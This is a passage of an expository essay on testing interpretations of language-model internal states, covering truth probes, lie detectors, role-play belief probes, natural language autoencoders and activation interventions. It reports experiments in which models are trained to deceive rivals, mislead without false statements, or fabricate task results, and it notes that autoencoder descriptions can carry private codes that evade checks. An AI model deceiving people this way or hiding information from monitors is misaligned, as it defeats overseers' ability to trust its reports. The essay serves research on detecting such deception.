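| Sentence | Truth (*T*) | Polarity (*N*) | Association (*A*) |
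| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 |

This has the same structure as "black" and "mine" in Othello, with negation in place of the player's turn. *A* and *T* are equal on affirmative sentences, so affirmative training data don't determine how much weight a probe should put on each. Suppose it learns the total *T* + 1.5*A*. On affirmative sentences this is 2.5*T*, which always has the right sign. On negated sentences *A* = −*T*, so the total is −0.5*T*, which always has the wrong sign. A probe that learned *T* + 0.5*A* would be right about both kinds of sentence, but a researcher couldn't distinguish the two probes by their true-or-false answers on affirmative sentences.

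Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional part of the activations in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. One direction tracks truth in general, and the other is sensitive to whether a statement is affirmative or negated. This structure explains the earlier failures with "not". A probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences can separate the two directions. The detector they built this way was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% on more complex, realistic lies.

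Negated sentences also provide evidence against the "likely wording" reading. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France a higher probability than any other country, although France makes the sentence false. Truth and log probability therefore had a correlation of −0.63 in the negated city sentences and −0.89 in the negated Spanish ones. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text. It did well on the affirmative Spanish sentences but worse than chance on sets where likely statements tended to be false. Truth probes did much better. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary, which have little in common with number comparisons apart from being true or false.

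Marks and Tegmark use simple, uncontroversial statements, so people agree about which ones are true. They acknowledge that they therefore can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

Accuracy doesn't pick out one direction in the activations either. Marks and Tegmark trained one probe on the city sentences by logistic regression, which looks for the best dividing line between two classes. They made another by taking the difference between the average true and average false activation. The two probes were about equally accurate on the Spanish sentences. But when the researchers added each direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false Spanish sentences, the averaged direction moved the model 77% of the way towards treating them as true, and the logistic one only 13%. The direction for likely text, which predicts truth poorly, moved it 70% of the way. So a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably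 indicate how strongly its direction affects the model.

### Contrast-consistent search

All these probes need labels, and people can only label sentences whose truth they already know. Burns and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2022, called contrast-consistent search. The researcher writes pairs such as "The earth is flat" (*x*⁺) and "The earth is not flat" (*x*⁻), without marking which is true. The probe *p* gives each a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

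[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is small when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should. The second is small when one of the numbers is close to 0, which discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. If *p* gives 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is 0 + 0.16. If it gives 0.99 and 0.01, the loss is 0 + 0.0001. Training therefore pushes every output towards 0 or 1, however unsure the model may be, so the numbers are not the model's credences.

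Truth would bring the loss to zero, but as Farquhar and colleagues pointed out in 2023, so would anything else. Take any yes/no feature *f* of a pair, such as whether it mentions a planet, and write 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let *p*(*x*⁺) = *f* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *f*. Then:

*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻)) = *f* − (1 − (1 − *f*)) = 0

min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)) = min(*f*, 1 − *f*) = 0

The method has a partial defence. To output *f* for one sentence and 1 − *f* for its negation, the probe has to find that combination in the activations, and there is no obvious reason for a network to compute "mentions a planet, unless negated". There are reasons for it to compute truth, which reverses under negation anyway. If truth were the most prominent feature that behaves like this, the search would probably find it. But its success would then depend on which features happen to be prominent in the network,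 and the loss doesn't show whether the search has succeeded.

Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments show how Burns and colleagues' method can fail. Burns and colleagues had reported accuracies that were often above 80%, though only 62.1% on GPT-J, the one model in their study with the same general design as today's chatbots. Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The minimum is 50%, because a probe that is usually wrong can have its answers reversed. One probe in the last layer had learned to detect "not", giving affirmative sentences an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although only about half of each were true. This happened even after the team rescaled the activations for the two kinds of sentence separately, which was supposed to hide the difference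 between them.

Stricter consistency requirements would remove some unwanted features, but not all. The probabilities of any property and its negation add up to 1. This holds for "true and commonly believed" and "false or not commonly believed" just as it does for "true" and "false", so a probe for the combined property can be perfectly coherent.

### Truth and the answer a model should give

People want truth probes to catch models that learn to deceive their users, but this is a harder case. A probe might work while the model is honest, then score far below chance once the model deceives. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that such a probe may never have been a truth probe, so its failure doesn't establish that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

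In Jayabahu's experiment, the prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't show which answer the model gave. The labels "the bit is 1" and "the answer I should give is 1" are identical on trials with an ally and opposite on trials with a rival.

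Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random trial in which the bit is 1 above a random trial in which it is 0. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards to play the game, lied to rivals on every test trial. A probe trained only on ally trials ranked almost every pair of rival trials backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer, averaged over three training runs.

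Whenever the probe ranks a pair of rival trials wrongly for the bit, it ranks them correctly for the prescribed answer, so the two AUROCs must add up to 1. The same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Another probe, which Jayabahu trained on both ally and rival trials, scored 1.000 for the bit on the same activations, so the activations still contained information about the bit.

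That second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The probe may also be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu partly addressed this with a version in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but in this version it stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000. This suggests it wasn't simply reading a word from the prompt. However, the models deceived rivals only some of the time in this version.

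A low score for the ally-trained probe isn't inevitable either. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Ally trials alone can't show which outcome to expect. Testing on more allies would not have distinguished two probes that Jayabahu found in Llama-3.1-8B. Both were perfect on new ally trials with the same prompt, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

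A similar confusion affects probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions. Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no value for the bit and so could not be lies. The probes still separated the two kinds of instruction, so they were at least partly detecting what the model had been told to do.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models that were prompted to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. Cooney then tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which the models' written reasoning confirmed. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. A judge that read the models' reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though partly because the models had been selected for beliefs that show up in that reasoning.

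Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead without stating anything false. For such answers, the readings "the statement is false" and "the model is deceiving" predict different things, so a detector for one can't replace a detector for the other.

### Models that play a role

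Role-play can help test whether a truth probe tracks what the model takes to be true or what it is about to say. A chatbot playing Aristotle will say that the sun goes round the Earth. During the role-play, the probe's score for that sentence should rise if the probe tracks what the model is about to say, and stay low if it tracks what the model takes to be true.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 characters, of whom ten were historical figures and five were typical people of their time. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed (one of Darwin's is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves) and another 120, on the same topics, that the character would have rejected. They trained the probes on 800 true sentences and 800 false sentences from Marks and Tegmark's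 data and set the scale so that the average false sentence scored 0 and the average true sentence scored 1.

A prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, and it hardly changed what the probe classified as true. The team also compared three kinds of training. The first used 300 answers written in character. The second, Open Character Training, used a description of the character's voice and worldview, followed by self-descriptions written in character. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly much more widely. The probe scored different statements in this last case, and its score changed most for denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible.

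The researchers also put a false claim in the model's mouth and challenged it, to see whether it would defend the claim, and asked questions whose answers depended on it. Sturgeon and colleagues report these results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
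| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first row is good evidence against the reading "what the model will say". The models in that row talked like the character, but the probe's score barely moved, and they usually gave up the claim when challenged. The link between the score and whether a model defends a claim also appeared in individual statements, though it was weaker. The model defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it.

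The evidence against the readings "plausible" and "once widely believed" is weaker. After the model was trained on in-character answers, the falsehoods the character believed scored 0.43 on average. Training had raised their scores by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average falsehood. The model might be unsure about them, or the probe might partly track how plausible a sentence sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track likelihood or coherence rather than belief.

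This probe resisted role-play, whereas Jayabahu's ally-trained probe closely followed the prescribed answer. A likely reason is that the activations were read at different positions in the text. Jayabahu read them just before the model gave its answer, when it needs to have that answer ready. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a statement in the user's message, before the model has anything to answer. A probe's success at one position is therefore weak evidence about what the same direction means at another.

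### Comparison with randomised networks

Probes can also succeed on networks that have learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of the language model BERT with random numbers, and probes trained on the resulting network still told positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. The title of their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

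A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that whatever pattern "terrible" produces goes with bad reviews. The probe learns this association itself, since the network only re-encodes the words. In that case, high accuracy is no evidence that the network represents sentiment.

The remedy is to train the same kind of probe on many randomised copies of the network. The estimated *p*-value is (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1), where *B* is the number of copies and *k* is the number on which the probe does at least as well as on the real network. Méloux and colleagues used 20 copies. If none of them matches or beats the real network, the *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one does, it is 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the threshold.

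By this test, no layer of the trained BERT did significantly better than the random copies at sentiment, although every layer had easily beaten guessing. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed. For the locations of places, the last layers of another model did better than copies that kept the original word representations but had random weights everywhere else. Méloux and colleagues rightly consider the comparison a very low bar. It can only rule out readings on which training made no difference. If the network had learned to track either "true" or "commonly believed", both readings would pass.

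Truth probes are less exposed to this problem than sentiment probes if the dataset is well made. Marks and Tegmark chose the incorrect countries for their false sentences in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be false than any other. A probe given only scrambled words would have little basis for classifying sentences about a new city, since no single word indicates whether a sentence is true.

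### Choosing the test inputs

All of this suggests a simple procedure. Before running a test, write down what each rival reading predicts for each input, and keep the inputs on which they disagree. Here are four readings of a state that a truth probe has picked out, with the prediction of each for whether the state will be on:

| Input | True | Commonly believed | Likely wording | Answer the model should give |
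| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Paris is in France", honest model | on | on | on | on |
| "Paris is not in France", honest model | off | off | on | off |
| "Bats are blind", honest model | off | on | on | off |
| "Paris is in France", model told to lie | on | on | on | off |

The first row doesn't help to choose among the four readings, and adding more sentences like it wouldn't either. Together, the other three rows give each reading a different pattern of predictions. In practice, each row should contain many sentences with varied topics and wording, because a single example may differ from the others in some unnoticed way. Some of these sentences should go into the probe's training data, so that it has a chance to learn the right label, and the rest should be kept for the test.

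Sometimes researchers have no input that can separate two readings, such as "true" and "accepted by well-informed people today". Well-informed people are surely wrong about something, so these readings differ on some sentences. But to use such a sentence, a researcher would have to know that it is false when the best-informed people think it is true. (The same limit applies to any system trained to report what a model knows, if it is trained only on questions people can check.) Old mistakes like the aether can separate "true" from "accepted in the past", but not from "accepted today". A researcher could train a small network on texts about an invented world, choosing both the facts and what everyone believes, but would then have to assume that a large model trained on real text works the same way.

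Jayabahu's better probe needed labelled examples of deception, but a developer who wants to monitor a model that has never been caught lying has none. The developer could use lies the model produces on request, though Cooney's results suggest that these may not be a good substitute.

The reading that people usually care about most, "the model believes this," is the hardest to test. To separate it from "this is true," researchers need sentences that the model is wrong about, and they need to know it is wrong without relying on the probe. A high probe score alone doesn't show that the probe has found beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor can forecast very well by reversing the uncle's advice, but the forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle doesn't act on them. Behaviour can provide some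 of the missing evidence, for example when a model defends a false claim and reasons from it, but a belief also has to fit with the system's other attitudes. Until researchers have such evidence, they can assert only what the surviving readings have in common, such as that the state differs between sentences that informed people accept and those they reject.

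## Testing whether a description can rebuild the state

Unlike a probe, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no labels. One language model describes an activation in words, and another produces a reconstruction of the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have contained a lot of information about the state. But a description that is good enough to rebuild the state can still contain false claims about it.

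### How an NLA works

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models and several open models. Both parts of an NLA begin as copies of the model under study.

The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace that token's list of numbers with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs in the usual way.

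The reconstructor estimates the original activation from the description alone. It is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the original activation came from, which for the Claude NLAs was usually about two-thirds of the way through. To produce the estimate, it multiplies its own activation by a learned matrix and adds a constant vector.

Untrained copies don't work because the verbalizer has never been trained to take an activation in place of a word, and it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore started by training both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut off snippets of text at random points and asked Claude which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next, with the final feature always about the last token. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to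 produce the activation from the summary. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what a model reading that text might be computing.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. In the open-model version, the verbalizer generates several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor uses each description to estimate the activation. A description receives more reward when its estimate is closer to the original, as measured by squared distance, and training makes the better descriptions more likely. Meanwhile, ordinary training moves the reconstructor's estimates closer to the originals. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-start style helps keep the text readable. Some early runs without a warm start degenerated into garbled text even as their scores improved.

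The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). If *h* is an activation, *ĥ* the estimate and *h̄* the average of all activations, then:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Always guessing the average activation gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Suppose the only activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the estimates are (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), each has a squared error of 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08, so the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. Real NLAs typically reach 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

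Nothing in this formula refers to truth. Whether a high FVE is evidence for what a description says has to be settled by experiment.

### Evidence that the descriptions carry information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions in five settings where the right answer was known. Scores improved with training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. On one set of classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all these tests, so the tests are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that an NLA reveals anything new.

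A description could do well on such questions by conveying little more than the topic. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, therefore used pairs of closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model had to answer a question like "Who lent the book?" from a description alone. If the descriptions conveyed only the topic, the right answer would be equally probable given the description of either text. After the warm start, it was typically 2 to 3 times as probable given the description of the right text, and after a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning on three open models, about 3 to 11 times as probable.

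Descriptions can also contain information that the model doesn't report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to estimate the age group of bloggers, the period of old books and the first language of people writing in English. They phrased each question in 32 ways, and for almost every phrasing, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The much larger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the text contained the clues, and Qwen3-8B had apparently picked up some that it couldn't report.

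The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which an odd choice of words stands for something unrelated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. The FVE fell much further when they condensed a description to two or three sentences, but condensing also removes information.

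However, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes in all five standard training runs of small NLAs built for synthetic texts in which every fact was known. The reconstruction depended on false wording. Most of that dependence disappeared when Dingeto used a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer, while true claims still influenced the reconstruction.

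Paraphrasing wouldn't catch every code either. Suppose an NLA always writes "lamp" for "key" and "key" for "lamp", and its reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the state. A faithful French translation would preserve the swap. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a consistent relabelling of this kind leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, even though anyone who takes the words at face value learns something false. No reconstruction score can therefore certify what a reader will learn from the descriptions. In practice, the warm start and the penalty for drifting from it keep the words close to their normal meanings.

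### Deleting claims one at a time

The best evidence that the score is related to the truth of a description comes from a deletion test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into separate claims about the text, and a judge model marked each as true or false. They then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. It rose more when they deleted true claims than false ones. Among the false claims, it rose more when they deleted those related to the text than unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the change in error is only weak evidence about any single claim.

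True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions rather than relying on single statements.

Since true claims help more, one might expect training to get rid of the false ones. It didn't. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Lek and colleagues found something worse in their three open models, where unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. (A claim can lack support in the text and still be true of the model, so this isn't quite a rate of falsehood.)

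I think the deletion test suggests why false claims survive. In one case, the NLA claimed that a text about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the text didn't name. The title is wrong, but it plausibly moves the reconstructor's estimate correctly towards Korean history, so the verbalizer gets a higher reward for including it than for leaving it out. Naming the right source might increase the reward further, but the activation may not contain that detail. Dingeto found that probes on Qwen2.5-7B were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general gist.

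### Starting an NLA from false descriptions

If good reconstruction required true descriptions, an NLA that started out writing falsehoods would have to become truthful to score well. In the summer of 2026, researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. Using Anthropic's released code, they trained two NLAs that differed only in what Claude wrote for the warm start. For one, Claude wrote sensible summaries as usual. For the other, Claude had to identify the important features of the text and then write something related but entirely false.

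For example, one snippet advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and stopped at the word "wheat". Claude correctly gave "wheat" as the last word, but falsely wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century and that "wheat" belonged to a numbered list of grains in which "barley" would come next. Claude nearly always got the last word right, even when told to make every statement false.

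After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts. It gave partial credit and skipped claims it couldn't check.

| | Sensible start | False start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVE when the warm-started reconstructor reads Claude's own descriptions | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the NLA after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text, before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
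| Claims true of the text, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start almost caught up with the other NLA in reconstruction, even though more than 99% of its claims were still false. Reinforcement learning made its claims slightly more accurate, but made the other NLA's claims much less accurate while improving that NLA's reconstruction.

Two controls suggest that reinforcement learning was strong enough to undo what the verbalizer had learned in the warm start. In one, every warm-start description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add it every time, then stopped completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the way through reinforcement learning. In the other, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions, with metaphors about its merchants, to make it harder to remove. Only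 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% after 200. At the end, two of 1,000 mentioned it, neither with any sign of affection, and one of those was about Carthage College.

Reinforcement learning can remove words that don't help the reconstructor. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a remark about Carthage that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping to tell activations apart. Training removed useless words, but it could keep Claude's false descriptions because they differed from text to text and so could help the reconstructor.

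The researchers offered two explanations for how such false descriptions can work so well. One is that the few true words are enough, especially those about the last token. *Some observations about NLA explanations* supports this with an analysis of the NLA for Gemma 3 12B. Its descriptions nearly always have three paragraphs: one on the kind of document, one quoting and explaining the nearby context, and one on the last token. Removing the last paragraph harmed the reconstruction far more than removing the first two together, which had little effect. The Qwen researchers also trained an NLA using only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 in a shorter run, compared with 0.70 for the full descriptions.

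The last paragraph contains information about more than the last token, though. For a text about strength training that broke off at "exer", the sensible-start NLA wrote that "exer" probably continued as "exercise routine", which also reveals the topic. However, *NLA thought anchors*, which compares activations from correct and incorrect answers, reports that the first sentence matters most for reconstruction, so the last paragraph may not matter most in every NLA or at every kind of token.

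The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one sort of thing for texts about crafts and another for texts about sport, the reconstructor can learn to infer the topic from the invention. For the same strength-training text, the false-start NLA described a book about designing exercise programmes. The book was invented, but the topic of exercise was correct. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

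A quick follow-up experiment suggests the same thing. This NLA was meant to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing it, but it invented passages that usually had roughly the right subject or tone, and often the right last word. Its FVE was also 0.67.

All of these experiments used a small, rather old Qwen model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's own run on that model. Even the sensible-start NLA was much less truthful than the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, whose claims were true 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The false start might work less well on a model like Opus 4.6. However, the Opus 4.6 NLA was far more truthful than the Qwen NLAs despite its lower FVE of 0.61, so there is little reason to treat FVE as a measure of truthfulness across models either.

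### Identifying a state without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a sentence only has to identify a state to rebuild it, not say what the state does. In the paper's example, an NLA describes a state as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. Those two words may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the state. Deleting the part about softening bad news would then change nothing, and replacing it with a false story, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only by changing the reconstruction.

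The same problem arises for attitudes. "The model believes that the key is in the chest" and "The model is supposing that the key is in the chest" share almost all the words that would help locate the activation. If the reconstructor gives the same estimate for both, we can't use the test to choose between them. If the second description gives a better reconstruction, that might only be because "supposing" tends to go with fiction and the text is a story.

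In the deletion test, true claims contributed more than false ones, which looks like an objection. Šekrst and Geld reply that the test deleted only claims about the text, which help to identify the state, and no claims about what the state was doing. They also argue that the results fall in the order one would expect if only closeness mattered, because true claims about a text are usually closest to its activation, related falsehoods are a bit further away, and unrelated falsehoods are furthest.

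Their reply seems right about what the deletion test covered, but a reconstruction score might still support a claim about what a state does. A reconstructor trained on many correct descriptions of what states do might learn how the activations differ, and the right description would then tend to score better. Current NLAs have no such training data. Their vocabulary for what the model is "thinking" comes from Claude's guesses in the warm start, and no later stage checks those guesses against what the model is doing.

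Deleting a claim is also a blunt test, even for claims about the text, because it removes the topic along with the true information about it. Dingeto instead changed each claim into a false alternative on the same topic. Across 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the change made the reconstruction noticeably worse only about 2% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because the method also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation, but the score still depended mostly on the gist of the description.

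Denamganaï tested how much this matters to a reader. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and several fluent alternatives with one or two details changed. A judge then ranked the accounts. Denamganaï scored the judge on a scale from 0%, its performance when given evidence from the wrong conversation, to 100%, a perfect ranking. With the NLA's description, the judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, while with the conversation itself it scored at least 92%. Yet the descriptions were good enough to identify which conversation an account was about. This fits the distinction between identifying and describing, but it also shows that the descriptions fail on more basic details than Šekrst and Geld's examples suggest. The accounts differed in plain facts about the conversation, and the descriptions were too unreliable to distinguish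 even those.

Denamganaï also tested a claim about the model's own processing, a kind of claim that Šekrst and Geld found the deletion test didn't cover. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and a second run without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found no improvement after the first 100 steps of training. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe makes that less likely for the two models it was used on, where the information seems to be present in the activations but lost when they are turned into descriptions.

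Some evidence points the other way. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete, and kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so. Descriptions of the activations at the made-up result sometimes used phrases like "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as fake. Only about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts were judged to suggest this. This is encouraging, but the transcript also showed that the task was impossible, so the verbalizer might have been describing the situation rather than the model's representation of its own behavior.

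### Proposed repairs

The most direct repair is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing used a judge model to do this during training. When they used it throughout, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which is an easy way to avoid errors. Using it only for the last 50 steps made the checkable claims considerably more accurate with little loss elsewhere. However, they told the judge to ignore claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state. The repair therefore doesn't correct claims about attitudes, and it might make them more convincing by surrounding them with accurate ones.

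Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a description correctly says that it is one of the first two. The two remaining possibilities still average to (0, 0), and the best single estimate of length 1 still has an expected squared error of 2, so the description earns no reward even though it is true and informative. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also sees a noisy copy of the activation, and training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same description helps by ruling out (0, 1). On three open models, this reduced the share of claims that the text didn't support from 78–84% to 61–73%, while accuracy on classification questions stayed about the same.

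Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tried to recover the original text from the state instead of describing the state. They rewarded reconstructions that let a separate model answer questions about the original and that got names and numbers right. Their method recovered both gist and details better than the other tools they tested, though it also produced many more repetitive outputs than before. It could help establish what information a state contains about its input, but the recovered text isn't meant to report an attitude.

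Dingeto's repair changes the model under study by training it together with small linear classifiers to keep chosen facts readable from its activations. Independent probes can then check the NLA's descriptions of those facts. Dingeto edited descriptions to include false claims while keeping a good reconstruction score. The probe separated the false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 on a model without this training. But developers have to choose the facts in advance, and the classifiers, like probes, need correct labels.

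Šekrst and Geld propose keeping NLAs as they are and changing how people report the results. They want reports to separate the words that identify a state from the words that describe what it does, and to mark the descriptions of what it does as hypotheses until they pass an independent test. For this test, they suggest first editing the clause about what the state does. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score was not evidence for that clause. If it does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies.

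## Testing readings by changing the state

A description can be good enough to rebuild a state and still be wrong about what the state does. Interventions are a more direct test of what it does. If a state carries the proposition *p*, then changing it to carry not-*p* should make later processing proceed as if *p* were false. A reading that passes this test is counterfactually robust, meaning that it is right about what would happen if the state were different, as well as about what does happen.

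Suppose a model has read that the key is in the chest, and a researcher changes the state that seems to represent this. If the change alters what the model believes about the key's location, the model should stop sending people to the chest for the key and should predict that anyone who opens the chest expecting a key will be disappointed. Its answer about the chest's colour should stay the same. If only its directions to the key change, "the model is about to say 'chest'" is a better reading of the original state. The test becomes more demanding as the researcher checks more consequences, including answers that should not change.

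If the model is only supposing that the key is in the chest, changing the state should alter its answers within the story but not its answers about where the key really is.

### Swapping Texas for California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known intervention. As Šekrst and Geld recount it, the team asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A model could answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. But it might also have learned a direct association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin", in which case it wouldn't need to represent Texas.

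The team drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which others. It showed a feature associated with Texas becoming active before the model produced its answer. The team then suppressed that feature and inserted one associated with California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that relied only on the direct association should still have answered "Austin".

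The swap is good evidence that the model uses a representation of a US state to find the capital, but weaker evidence about what the suppressed feature represents. Šekrst and Geld point out that a network state that occurs with Dallas, Houston and El Paso might stand for Texas, for that group of cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. The answer "Sacramento" is mostly evidence about what the California feature does. Inserting the Texas feature into a question about a Californian city would be a more direct test, because "large southern city" fits the answer "Atlanta" as well as "Austin".

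"Texas" is also only a concept. The interpretation adds the proposition "Dallas is in Texas" because the feature becomes active in response to Dallas and then leads the model to name the capital of Texas. A researcher who wanted to attribute that belief to the model could make the same swap and ask for the state's governor or largest city. If those answers also became Californian, the reading would have passed a much harder test than one about capitals alone.

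A further complication is that the features belong to a substitute network. To draw the graph, the researchers trained this second network, which has more readable parts, to imitate the original. But Šekrst and Geld note that the original model gave the answer "Sacramento". If the substitute had misrepresented the computation, the effects it predicted would probably not have appeared in the original.

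### Editing an NLA description

Natural language autoencoders let a researcher choose an intervention by editing a sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an NLA's description of a state in Claude Opus 4.6, changed some of its words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. The difference between the two, Δ, is the direction in which the edit moves the state. The researchers then added that direction to the model's actual activation *h*:

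*h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

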